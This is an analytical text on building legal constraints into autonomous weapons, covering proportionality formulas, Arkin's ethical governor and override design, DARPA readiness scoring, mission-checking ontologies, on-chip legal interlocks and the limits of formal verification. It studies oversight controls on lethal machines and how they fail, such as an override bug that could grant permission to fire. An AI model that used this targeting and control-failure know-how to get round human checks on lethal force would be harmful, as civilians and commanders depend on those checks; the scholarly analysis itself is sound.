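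One reply is that a weapon can avoid the close cases. If H is zero, the formula is satisfied whatever the value of λ. A weapon that attacks only warships in empty water or launchers in open desert therefore hardly raises the question of proportionality, provided that its target is a military objective and its sensors would detect any civilians present. Sensors may not detect them all, since a camera cannot see people behind a wall.

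A less strict version uses two limits. Suppose a government decides that no reasonable commander would set λ below 0.1 or above 2. With an advantage of ten, the weapon could attack if expected deaths were at most one and would have to hold fire if they exceeded twenty. A person would decide the cases in between, including the strike on the launcher, with its five expected deaths. This seems a sensible use of a formula, although someone still has to choose the limits and put a figure on A. If the officers in the survey are typical, the middle band would also be wide, and many strikes near civilians would fall into it.

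Caution also has harmful effects. If a weapon never fires near civilians, the enemy has a good reason to put every launcher beside a block of flats, and a launcher that survives goes on killing people, who may also be civilians. International humanitarian law does not require an attacker to accept these effects, though a commander may choose to as a matter of policy.

#### A duty addressed to people

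Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the Galić standard refers to a reasonable person. Bruun and colleagues report on a 2022 workshop in Stockholm where 27 legal experts discussed how far people may rely on autonomous weapons to meet their duties. Participants gave several reasons for keeping people in the decision, including that some rules address humans specifically and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also cited the Martens clause, which invokes the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. States seem to agree that existing law does not prohibit people from using autonomous functions to support, inform and carry out parts of these judgements, but they disagree about where the limit lies.

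Some military lawyers go further and read Article 57 as requiring an analysis, but not requiring that a human do it. On that reading, a machine that did the analysis as well as a good commander would satisfy the law. This view is coherent, but comparing the machine with the commander again requires a benchmark, and none exists for proportionality.

The more promising reply leaves the duty with a commander, who does the weighing beforehand for a narrow setting. The order might allow a weapon to strike a launcher of this type in this courtyard until midnight, if its estimate of civilian deaths is no higher than five. The commander has then considered this bridge, this brigade and these flats, and has in effect chosen λ for one evening. That is a real proportionality judgement, unlike a figure of twenty deaths per militant for a whole war. Bruun and colleagues found that states differ on how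 far in advance such a judgement may be made, and that most think it depends on the circumstances.

The narrow order still has the same weakness as the gliding bomb. If the brigade commander postpones the crossing at ten o'clock, the permission stays in force for two more hours, although the reason for it has gone. An earlier expiry would help a little, but making the permission depend on the crossing would help more. The order to postpone the crossing would then also withdraw the permission, as long as it reached the weapon, and the officer giving it would not have to remember the launcher.

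## The ethical governor, a software check on lethal force

Between 2007 and 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software meant to keep a weapon within the terms its commander sets, such as permission to strike one launcher until midnight. His *ethical governor* sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and it blocks any proposal that breaks the encoded laws of war or rules of engagement. The name comes from the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, counts the design among the first in-depth attempts to build ethical control into autonomous weapons.

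The US Army Research Office paid for the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Arkin spent the first year surveying military people, roboticists and policy makers, the second designing the system, and the third building and testing a prototype.

### The claim that robots could behave better than soldiers

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* defends Arkin's hypothesis that robots, though imperfect, could obey the law better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, even if that means being destroyed. It has no anger or fear. It could carry sensors that people lack and combine information from many sources faster than they can. A robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, and Arkin thought its presence alone might prevent some.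 He also hoped that robots would avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that investigators suspected on the *Vincennes*.

To show how soldiers behave, he cited a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
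| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Just under 10% said their unit modified the ROE to accomplish the mission. Soldiers with high anger levels were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

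These figures are a good reason not to assume that human decisions are lawful, but they are weaker evidence for armed robots. The survey counted needlessly hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, as mistreatment, which is a different failing from shooting at the wrong target. The Patriot crew destroyed the Tornado because of a wrong symbol on a screen, not out of revenge, and a robot without emotions can be given a wrong symbol too. Arkin was also comparing real soldiers with a machine that did not exist, and he had no figure for how often it would break the law.

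### From a proposal to a shot

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give the clearest formal version. Let P be the set of all the responses a robot could make, and ρ (rho) any one of them. Some responses are lethal, and some of those are unethical, meaning here that they violate the encoded law or ROE. Arkin calls this last group P<sub>l-unethical</sub>. The governor has to guarantee that, for every response that reaches the weapon,

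ρ ∉ P<sub>l-unethical</sub>

The governor blocks any proposed response in the forbidden group from reaching the weapon. It substitutes either a permissible alternative or the null response, ∅, which means not firing.

To sort the responses, the governor uses two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the ROE. Obligations, which require the robot to use force, come only from the ROE. Suppose a mission has prohibitions f₁ to f<sub>m</sub> and obligations o₁ to o<sub>n</sub>, each of which is either true or false of a proposed attack. The attack can go forward only if

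not (f₁ or f₂ or … or f<sub>m</sub>) and (o₁ or o₂ or … or o<sub>n</sub>)

The robot must hold fire if any prohibition is true or if no obligation is true. The second condition makes the default as restrictive as the Sanremo model's. The formula leaves the robot no discretion. Soldiers sometimes let a lawful target go, but Arkin's robot has no category for an attack that is permitted but not required.

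The whole process runs as follows, provided that someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.

1. The robot's controller proposes an attack.
2. The governor converts sensor data, mission orders and outside intelligence into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
3. It checks whether the robot's certainty about the target reaches a threshold that people set before the mission. If not, the robot can manoeuvre for a better look.
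4. It checks the prohibitions.
5. It checks the obligations.
6. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with acceptable collateral damage.
7. It lets the attack proceed or blocks it. If a constraint blocked the attack, the governor reports which one, so that the robot or its commander can plan again.

One demonstration is based on a 2006 news report that US forces had declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. A simulated drone finds enemy soldiers in a cemetery. They are inside a kill zone, and the controller proposes an attack. One prohibition applies whenever the drone has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Because the program counts the cemetery as a landmark, the governor blocks the attack at step 4.

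The prototype labels that prohibition "Laws of war", but it is stricter than IHL, which protects cultural property from attack but does not give immunity to every soldier near it. Whoever wrote the prohibition had therefore already interpreted the law, in this case cautiously.

### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

A second demonstration reaches the collateral damage step. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The drone finds a small enemy convoy inside a kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south.

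The controller proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy the drone identifies. No prohibition rules out the attack, and one obligation applies: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." The governor starts its search with the most effective weapon, the GBU-12, which in the prototype's invented data has a 90% chance of neutralising a small convoy. It discards release points that would break a prohibition, for instance by damaging the hospital. It then searches the remaining points for the one with the least "carnage", an estimate that combines casualties and structural damage. It compares the result with this table, where military necessity is a score for the target's importance.

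| Military necessity | Collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The targets in this mission had a score of 2. The governor found a release point that would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi. It classed that as low damage and allowed the bomb.

The table serves the same purpose as λ in the launcher example. If someone had entered a 1 instead of a 2, the governor would have rejected that use of the bomb. At level 5 the table permits any amount of harm, which cannot be a correct statement of proportionality. Arkin and his co-authors call the values purely hypothetical, but replacing them with real ones would require an agreed scale, which lawyers and officers do not have.

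Another flaw in the search, as published, is that it stops at the first weapon whose damage is acceptable and tries a less effective one only if the stronger one fails that test. It would therefore have accepted the bomb without checking whether the Hellfires could hit the convoy and spare the taxi. In the prototype's data, a Hellfire has a 20% chance of neutralising the convoy and endangers civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. Four independent shots would have about a 59% chance of success (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander might still reasonably prefer the bomb, but the duty to take precautions requires somebody to consider the missiles. Arkin also wanted this step to embody the principle that an attacker must try to reduce civilian deaths and not merely tolerate them, which requires the same. A programmer could easily fix the flaw by making the software compare every weapon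 before choosing.

### Guilt points and signatures

Another component, the *ethical adaptor*, responds when an attack goes worse than the robot predicted. It adds points to a variable called guilt, though Arkin and his co-authors state explicitly that the robot feels nothing. As the total rises, the adaptor switches off weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, the robot can do only unarmed work such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed what happened.

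In the paper's example, a bomb unexpectedly kills two civilians and badly damages a building. With the sample weights, the two deaths add 2 points, exceeding the permitted casualties adds 50, and exceeding the permitted damage adds 25. A scaling factor of 0.75 for the mission's importance reduces the total to about 58 out of 100. These weights are placeholders, but they make the adaptor mostly a check on bad predictions, because civilian deaths within the permitted level add very little to the score. The adaptor also needs information about the deaths, and in this case soldiers on the ground discovered them.

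*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) adds a *responsibility advisor*, which records who authorised what. Before a mission, it checks the operator's identity and training date. The operator picks a mission that a superior has approved, then reads and accepts each obligation to use force, one at a time, along with any prohibition that has changed since training. The operator then types their name to accept responsibility. Under this scheme, the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code also carry responsibility.

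The advisor also handles overrides. One operator can stop the robot from firing at any time. Overriding the governor to make the robot fire should take two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, and the system would immediately notify military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and his co-authors suggest it may be wiser to leave out this second override, so that the system can err only by not firing.

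Both kinds of override use a single logical operation that reverses the governor's answer, which could be dangerous. Suppose an operator presses override to stop an attack just as new evidence changes the governor's answer from yes to no. The reversal would then give permission to fire. The two-person rule should catch this, but only if the software applies it to the governor's latest answer. The Patriot director's 2003 order to bring launchers to "ready" had a similarly unintended effect.

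### What the prototype showed

Arkin's team ran the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. The demonstrations showed that software can store prohibitions and obligations, apply them before a shot, change the weapon's release point, and report which constraint blocked an attack. This is useful because much of the measurable part of ROE consists of such prohibitions and obligations.

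The prototype received "target discriminated" as a fact and the target's importance as a number, so it did not have to determine whether the people in the cemetery were soldiers. Arkin and his co-authors say they assume accurate identification, which in 2012 they described as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They did not measure how often the governor would make mistakes with realistic sensor data, or compare it with soldiers facing the same decisions. The responsibility advisor had an even smaller test, in which an experimenter played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared. Later experiments would have to test whether the screens made real operators more careful.

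Later work often makes the same assumptions. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a way of weighting ethical considerations and tests it on a simulated weapon facing an armoured formation. The weapon starts with trusted target recognition and reliable proportionality scores.

### Objections and Arkin's replies

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, disputes the assumption about perception. A camera can find a person and perhaps a rifle, but IHL defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer no feature to program the robot to detect. Telling civilians from combatants often requires understanding what people are doing and why. Arkin agrees that the problem is hard but replies that better sensors and shared data should eventually let machines outperform people, and that meanwhile a robot can wait when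 it is uncertain. Waiting protects civilians in doubtful cases but not when the robot is confidently wrong, because the governor would then apply its rules correctly to a false statement with a high certainty score.

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that applying IHL means interpreting it, and that under the law a human is expected to do the interpreting and answer for the result. Better sensors would not resolve this objection. Arkin argues that the law of war is unusually well codified, so a robot with a narrow mission needs far less moral reasoning than a person does in ordinary life. His argument is convincing for a no-strike list or the edge of a kill zone, but much less so for proportionality. Nallur writes that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional. Arkin himself listed the general difficulties in a chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament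 office: ethical rules are abstract, their terms change meaning with context, and they can conflict.

Asaro and another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, also doubt that anyone could fairly be blamed for a crime committed by such a weapon. Sparrow argues that holding the commanding officer responsible would be unjust. Arkin's answer is the responsibility advisor, which makes people accept responsibility beforehand. It would certainly help investigators find out who authorised a mission, but a signature is less likely to make the blame fair. An operator who ticked "Enemy convoys must be engaged" in the morning did not know about the taxi, and depended on software and a necessity score that other people had supplied.

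The governor is also hard to verify. Engineers can prove that it will block an attack whenever "near a cultural landmark" is set to true, but not that the statement will be set to true every time there is a cemetery below. Nallur adds that designers must choose the rules in advance, so the robot may have none for a situation they did not foresee, and that one well-known method of formal proof assumes a context they did foresee. Arkin's defence is that he kept machine learning out of the ethical components, so people can read and correct every constraint. That is an advantage over a neural network that decides whether to fire. But modern target recognition depends on neural networks, so the governor's readable rules would still act on statements that nobody can check in the same way.

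Arkin has never argued for fielding such weapons before they work. In 2013 he supported a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards, but he opposed a permanent ban, arguing that it might lead to civilian deaths that better weapons could prevent. In his 2017 chapter, he estimated that battlefield use of ethical autonomy was "likely a decade or two away". In 2019 he joined several researchers, including the ban advocates Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, in proposing a temporary moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people.

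A moratorium of this kind needs a test for when to lift it. Arkin's usual standard is that the system perform better than a soldier. This is harder to measure than it sounds, because a tester would have to decide which soldiers to compare the system with, in which situations, and who judges the answers when lawyers disagree.

### Scoring a weapon's readiness

He has recently been trying to build part of such a test. The work belongs to ASIMOV, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it (DARPA, 2024). DARPA awarded seven contracts, none for building weapons. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

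In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2025 workshop paper, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose *autonomous readiness levels*, which score a weapon on each of five Defense Department principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For "responsible", 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means minimal legal compliance as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. Optional letters mark abilities the law doesn't require, such as actively reducing civilian harm or helping with a dilemma like a hostile child soldier. A soldier might decline to shoot the child even when the law allows it, an option the original governor lacked.

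Evaluators would break the claim "this weapon acts ethically" into smaller, observable claims. They would then combine the difficulty of the task, the weapon's documented capabilities and its behaviour in many simulated variants of a mission. The paper gives the example of a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi, but reports no scores yet. The lawyer who defines level 1 of the marking scheme would also have to decide whether bombing beside the taxi was lawful, so the disputed judgement would move from the weapon's software to the marking scheme.

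In *REBAR*, another DARPA-funded team (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports results from tests of a simulated drone that searches for targets such as a mobile radar. The team divided the same five principles into 135 observable behaviours and generated 215 versions of the mission, with civilians at varying distances and densities. Each behaviour gets a difficulty rating, and the drone gets a confidence figure, which is the share of behaviours it performed successfully.

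The score and the confidence figure have to be reported together, because a commander who saw only the score could think a drone had improved when it had done worse. In one worked example, a drone passes three tests rated 30, 50 and 80. It scores 30, the lowest rating among the tests it passed, with 100% confidence. In the next run it fails the easiest test. That test no longer counts toward the score, so the score rises to 50 while confidence falls to about 67%.

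In the main experiment, the drone distinguished civilians from enemies well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in the easier settings. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. The drone could recognise the civilians, so Sharkey's objection does not explain this failure. The drone needed a rule against marking targets near them, like the cemetery prohibition in Arkin's prototype.

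## Targeting law written as machine-checkable tests

Arkin's ethical governor applied whatever prohibitions it was given and took its collateral damage limits from an invented table. Later designers have tried to derive the tests from the treaty itself, to search a whole mission for contradictions before launch, and to put a commander's orders on a chip inside the weapon. Their work mostly concerns the step from facts to a decision, which a computer can perform very reliably. Getting the facts right is a separate problem. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft that their systems had misidentified as missiles.

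### Filters taken from the targeting cycle

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) bases its framework on the targeting cycle, the steps by which NATO staffs pick a target, match a weapon to it, strike and assess the result. An earlier paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers), links most of the tests to articles of Additional Protocol I.

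| Stage | Test | Source | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Is it a military objective? | Articles 48 and 57(2)(a)(i) | What the object or person is |
| Choosing a target | Would another target give similar advantage with less civilian harm? | Article 57(3) | Advantage and harm for each target |
| Choosing a weapon | Would the harm be excessive? | Article 57(2)(a)(iii) | Advantage, harm and a limit, p |
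| Choosing a weapon | Would another weapon or method do less harm for the advantage gained? | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | Advantage and harm for each option |
| Choosing a weapon | Does a treaty ban or restrict the weapon? | Weapons treaties | Weapon type and circumstances |
| Until the strike | Do the earlier answers still hold? | Article 57(2)(b) | Fresh data |

A further test is military and not legal: the attack has to meet the commander's goals, which the software stores as minimum scores.

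One part of the software lists the available attacks, removes those aimed at unlawful targets, predicts the possible effects of the rest and how likely they are, and scores those effects for military advantage and civilian welfare. Learned models such as neural networks could do much of this. The other part uses these results to run the tests, which are formulas that people have written and can read, so an investigator can later see which tests an attack passed and why.

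Zurek and colleagues think the scoring is harder than the balancing. One method uses a formula that starts from the weapon's effects and the number of people nearby. The other trains a model to predict people's ratings of many possible outcomes. Every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but how much worse destroying a museum and its art is than destroying a hotel with civilians inside is less clear. A model trained this way reproduces its raters' preferences, and the officers surveyed about the headquarters strike disagreed widely.

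For proportionality, the earlier paper allows an attack if

IH / MA ≤ p

where IH is incidental harm and MA is military advantage. This is the formula from the launcher example with p in place of λ. Neither paper proposes a value for p, so the exchange rate is still missing.

The 2023 paper replaces harm with a civilian welfare score, Civ, which falls as harm rises, and gives the test as MA ≤ p × Civ. As written, the test is backwards. If p × Civ is 8, an attack with an advantage of 5 passes, while one with the same harm and an advantage of 10 fails. The inequality is probably a mistake, because the paper's formula for minimising harm multiplies the two scores, which rewards both more advantage and less harm.

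### One launcher through the tests

In the earlier example, destroying the rocket launcher in the courtyard tonight would save about ten soldiers. Suppose the commander requires an advantage of at least 8 and sets p at 0.6, and the software has found three ways to attack. The figures for using the small bomb tonight come from the earlier example, and the other numbers are newly invented.

| Option | Advantage | Expected civilian deaths | Harm ÷ advantage |
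|---|---|---|---|
| Small bomb tonight | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Large bomb tonight | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Small bomb tomorrow, on an open road | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

First, the software has to recognise the truck as a launcher. Zurek and colleagues assume this ability in their model, though they say telling military aircraft from civilian ones will be easier than recognising a civilian who has joined the fighting.

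The next step is to predict the deaths. The average of five for the small bomb includes a 10% chance that the building's corner collapses and kills twenty people. But the software counts only outcomes with a "reasonable chance" of happening, and somebody has to choose that cut-off. At 15%, the collapse is excluded and expected deaths fall from five to three. With p at 0.4, that choice alone would make a forbidden strike permissible.

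The large bomb then fails two tests. It kills more people than the small bomb for the same advantage, and its ratio of 0.9 exceeds the limit. Tomorrow's strike does not meet the commander's goal, because the brigade crosses the bridge tonight. Dropping the small bomb tonight passes both tests, meets the goal and breaks no treaty.

It still fails, because the harm-minimising test picks the lowest ratio among all the options, which belongs to tomorrow's strike. An attack must pass every test, and each option now fails at least one, so the final list is empty. Zurek and colleagues take an empty list to mean that no attack can both meet the goal and comply with the law, which is wrong here. A programmer could fix this by discarding the options that miss the goal before looking for the least harmful one. At least the mistake makes the weapon hold fire, and a reader can find it by hand, which would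 be much harder if a neural network made the whole decision.

People keep several tasks under this framework. A commander decides which tests to delegate, and might give a drone only the test for minimising harm. Someone also sets the goals and p. Either a commander scores each option, or software learns to score options from ratings that people supply. The commander remains legally responsible in every case. Zurek and colleagues leave open whether ratings given months earlier amount to human control.

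*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), a companion paper, reports an experimental check of the formal model. But the framework has no working method of recognising targets and is not tied to any particular weapon. Taylor Woodcock helped write a related weighting model, *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), but concluded a year later that decision-support systems lacked the capacity for proportionality judgements. Maathuis (2026) writes that computational models for military decision support still rarely address automated proportionality assessment.

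### Missions checked before launch

The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* project begins with the mission order. It mainly covers unmanned vessels that may spend a long time far from their commander, where the commander can do little to correct them.

*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which planners write a mission as a chart of goals, using a restricted vocabulary that people can read and robots can execute. A goal can end in success, in final failure, or in the robot detecting that continuing would break a constraint. The method separates the third outcome from failure because a robot about to enter forbidden waters should usually respond differently from one with a dead engine.

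An ordinary format check can confirm that such an order is well formed, but Brutzman, Davis and colleagues say more is needed. They therefore translate the mission into an ontology, a set of logical statements about what kinds of things exist and how they may be related. A program called a reasoner works out what follows from these statements and reports contradictions.

*Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) charts a mission called "Sailor Overboard", in which a robot looks for a sailor in the water and tracks them until a ship arrives. Here is a simplified version with two constraints added for illustration. The robot must stay at least 50 metres from the sailor and must not leave its assigned area.

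| Goal | On success | On final failure | If about to break a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the sailor | Track the sailor | Report the search and return | Stop and ask the ship |
| Track the sailor | Await rescue by the ship | Search again | Back away and ask the ship |
| Await rescue by the ship | Mission complete | Report and await instructions | Back away and ask the ship |

If the planner assigns this mission to a drone that cannot measure distance, the reasoner rejects the mission while the drone is still on deck. The ontology requires a vehicle to be able to recognise when it is about to break any of its constraints, but the drone is listed as unable to do this for the 50-metre rule, which creates a contradiction. The reasoner can also detect a goal that the assigned vehicle cannot carry out. For an armed mission, planners can add a constraint requiring the robot to consult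 a commander before using lethal force.

The reasoner is less good at detecting omissions. The ontology's language, OWL, treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. If the planner names no vehicle that can measure the distance, the reasoner may infer that an unnamed one exists and report no problem. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring another checking language to address this problem.

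The ontology also records only that a distance constraint exists, not that the distance is 50 metres. The mission therefore passes even if a second instruction sends the drone to within 10 metres of the sailor to drop a life ring. Developers have to define the distances elsewhere, in text and diagrams, although Brutzman and colleagues suggest adding such details to the model later.

This project has more practical experience behind it than the Amsterdam framework. Its mission language grew out of years of experiments, including sea trials with two underwater robots, and the team has built a simulator and software that turns missions into runnable code. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report for the defence company Raytheon, applied the method to four naval missions, alternating logical checks with simulation. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that the claim that a robot will comply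 with its constraints still assumes it understands its surroundings well enough to recognise an imminent breach. That assumption is reasonable for a boundary on a chart, but for a rule such as "do not attack anyone who is surrendering", recognising the breach is most of the difficulty.

### Orders as clauses on a chip

*Law at the Speed of AI*, the November 2026 paper, proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would turn ROE and the commander's intent into clauses a machine can check. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and pairs its paragraphs with these clauses, each stating a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. The plan takes effect when an officer approves it. Before each act, a component called the legal interlock checks the proposed act against the clauses and allows it, denies it, forwards the question to a central system, or refers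 it to a person.

Clauses that have to work without a radio link run on a dedicated chip inside the vehicle, which can physically stop a forbidden action. In a fictional exercise called Operation ACME VIGIL, a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains with four clauses on its chip and two more on the central system. The chip blocks any manoeuvre that breaks one of its four clauses, even when the drone is out of contact. When the link returns, the drone sends back a record of its decisions and the central system checks them against the other two clauses, so it can detect a breach that happened while the link was down but cannot prevent it.

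For certain classes of engagement, each designated officer's interlock contributes part of a digital key, and the weapon can fire only when it has enough parts. An interlock is software and may be applying clauses its officer approved days before, so the weapon could have enough parts without several officers having considered the target. A drone out of contact presumably couldn't collect the parts, so a commander may have to choose between this safeguard and a weapon that works without a link.

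Another proposal is to train a model on the responsible person's past decisions. The model could block a proposed act or refer it for further approval, but could never permit an act the clauses forbid. This limit is sensible because a faulty model might block a legitimate shot or fail to stop a bad one, but could not expand what the weapon is allowed to do.

Nearly all of this remains a proposal. A simulation is comparing the harm done by AI agents with and without the architecture, but the results have not been published, and the paper defers lethal weapons to a sequel. The architecture is supposed to make several failures impossible "by construction", but the paper calls this a design claim that still needs a formal specification and a proof. The paper also warns that badly drafted clauses could do more harm than they prevent, and it leaves judgements of distinction and proportionality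 to the commander and the legal officer.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas testing tries only some of them. Suppose a firing program receives 20 true-or-false inputs, one of which is "protected". The inputs can combine in 1,048,576 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. With larger programs, engineers use logical arguments that cover whole groups of cases at once. The property to prove might be:

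if protected = true, then fire = false

Once engineers have proved that the program never fires while "protected" is true, that holds for every combination of inputs, provided the hardware runs the program correctly. No one can give as strong a guarantee about a tired soldier. The proof would also rule out bugs like the one in Arkin's override.

But as with the cemetery rule in Arkin's prototype, the proof does not show that "protected" will be true when the weapon is pointing at an ambulance.

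The size of this gap depends on the classifier. The simulated weapon in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* detects hostile armoured vehicles with 85% precision and 75% recall, meaning that 85% of the vehicles it labels hostile are hostile, and it finds 75% of the hostile vehicles present. Suppose developers measured those figures on 100 hostile vehicles and 1,000 protected ones. The classifier labels every vehicle either "hostile" or "protected", and a perfectly verified program fires at every vehicle labelled "hostile" and no others. The force then sends the weapon somewhere with just as many protected vehicles but only ten hostile ones.

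| | Test area | New area |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles present | 100 | 10 |
| Protected vehicles present | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks on hostile vehicles | 75 | 7.5 |
| Attacks on protected vehicles | 13 | 13 |
| Share of attacks that hit protected vehicles | 15% | 64% |
| Times the program breaks its rule | 0 | 0 |

The classifier still mislabels about 1.3% of protected vehicles, but, as with Patriot in 2003, there are few real targets, so these errors make up a larger share of the vehicles it identifies as targets. Proving the firing rule again would not change any of the figures in the table.

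Adding more locks helps only if they can fail separately. If each of three locks would wrongly approve one unlawful attack in ten, and their errors are independent, all three would approve one in a thousand. If all three read the label from the same classifier, a single wrong label gets past all of them, and the rate returns to one in ten. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that correlated failures weaken its layered safeguards. Separate officers with separate interlocks would therefore gain much more from separate sensors than from more copies of the same clauses.

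A proof also checks a program only against the written rule. An engineer could prove that a program follows the 2023 proportionality formula exactly as printed. The program would then reject attacks for having too much military advantage, an error that only someone who understands the law can notice.

Kwik and colleagues would test a weapon's sensors, predictions and scores statistically, for the specific task it will perform, and use formal and legal verification for the legal tests. This seems right, but it limits the overall assurance to what the statistical tests can provide.

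How many errors the law tolerates is disputed. In a position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) objects that users of a weapon triggered by a generalised target profile cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike. It considers weapons unlawful if their users cannot reliably direct them at specific military objectives. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstand distinction, which forbids making civilians the object of attack and attacking indiscriminately. On that view, some mistaken attacks would not by themselves make a weapon unlawful. It would still be hard to defend using one in the new area described above, where most of its attacks hit protected vehicles and a commander could have foreseen this.

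### Conflicts between rules, and exceptions

Verification is probably most useful for finding orders that contradict each other. Suppose one rule forbids firing into a corridor reserved for returning aircraft, and another requires the ship to engage any inbound missile within three miles. Each is reasonable on its own, and a staff officer might approve them on different days without noticing the conflict. A program that searches for situations where both rules apply will soon find one, such as an inbound missile in the corridor less than three miles from the ship. A computer can easily compare all 780 pairs in a set of 40 rules, which would be tedious for a person.

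The program can't show the staff which rule should take priority. A common solution is for a prohibition always to override a permission or an obligation. Arkin's governor worked in much the same way, as does the Amsterdam framework, in which one failed test blocks an attack. This is a safe default for a drone hunting launchers, but a ship that followed it would not stop the missile. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the mission plan has already settled competing priorities. In the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, the result depends partly on how much weight the drafters give each set of clauses. Either way, someone must have foreseen the conflict, or at least its general type.

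Ranking the rules helps with some conflicts. For measurable rules, software can check that a subordinate's order has not loosened a superior's. If the fleet allows automatic fire within 20 miles, a ship may set a limit of 15 miles but not 25. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a similar ceiling, under which delegated authority can never grow as it passes down the chain, although nobody has yet proved that the design enforces this.

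Exceptions are harder to encode because they have their own conditions. A weapon must not attack a hospital. But a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it to commit harmful acts, and even then the attacker must normally give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. A programmer can write this as a rule, an exception and a condition on the exception. The code must then determine whether men on the roof are an enemy mortar team or guards, whether anybody received the warning, and how much time is reasonable for moving patients on ventilators.

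*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) identifies three difficulties for a machine following such rules: the rules are of different kinds, their meaning varies, and following them can demand "global reasoning". The hospital example illustrates all three. Checking a ban on a type of bomb is a simple lookup, while "reasonable time" is a standard. "Harmful act" covers firing a mortar but not a guard carrying a rifle for self-defence. Almost any fact might be relevant, such as a power cut that has stopped the lifts.

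### Changing the rules in the field

A weapon out of contact keeps using the last rules it received. Suppose a drone loses its link at 14:30, and at 15:00 the staff adds a clinic to the no-strike list. If the drone's authority to attack lasts until 18:00 and the link never returns, it can attack the clinic for three hours under an outdated list. If its authority lapses one hour after the last contact, that period shrinks to 30 minutes. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture provides for such limits, and the officer who approves the mission sets them.

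A short limit lets an enemy disarm the drone by jamming the link for an hour. The right limit depends on how fast the situation is changing, so a drone over open sea could reasonably keep its authority much longer than one over a city where aid agencies move every day. Missing an update that tightens the rules may get people killed, while missing one that relaxes them usually means only a lost opportunity. This is a reason to make permissions expire by default and keep prohibitions in force until someone removes them.

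An update may also reach only some weapons. The architecture compares the versions two systems used, but for most kinds of action it detects a mismatch only afterwards. If only one of two drones has the new no-strike list, that drone may reject the clinic as a target while the other can still attack it. Engagements that need several parts of a key are the exception, because one out-of-date component cannot authorise them alone.

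Every change also affects the evidence that the weapon is safe. After editing a clause, engineers can rerun the proof and the search for conflicts, perhaps within minutes. Retraining the classifier requires fresh statistical tests and possibly another legal review, even if the written rules stay the same. *Law at the Speed of AI* would treat an unauthorised learning update as grounds for withdrawing the weapon's authority. Even an authorised update could leave the force with a difficult choice. If the enemy repaints its vehicles, the tested classifier may no longer recognise them, and its replacement may not have passed any tests yet.

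## Language models asked to apply the law of war

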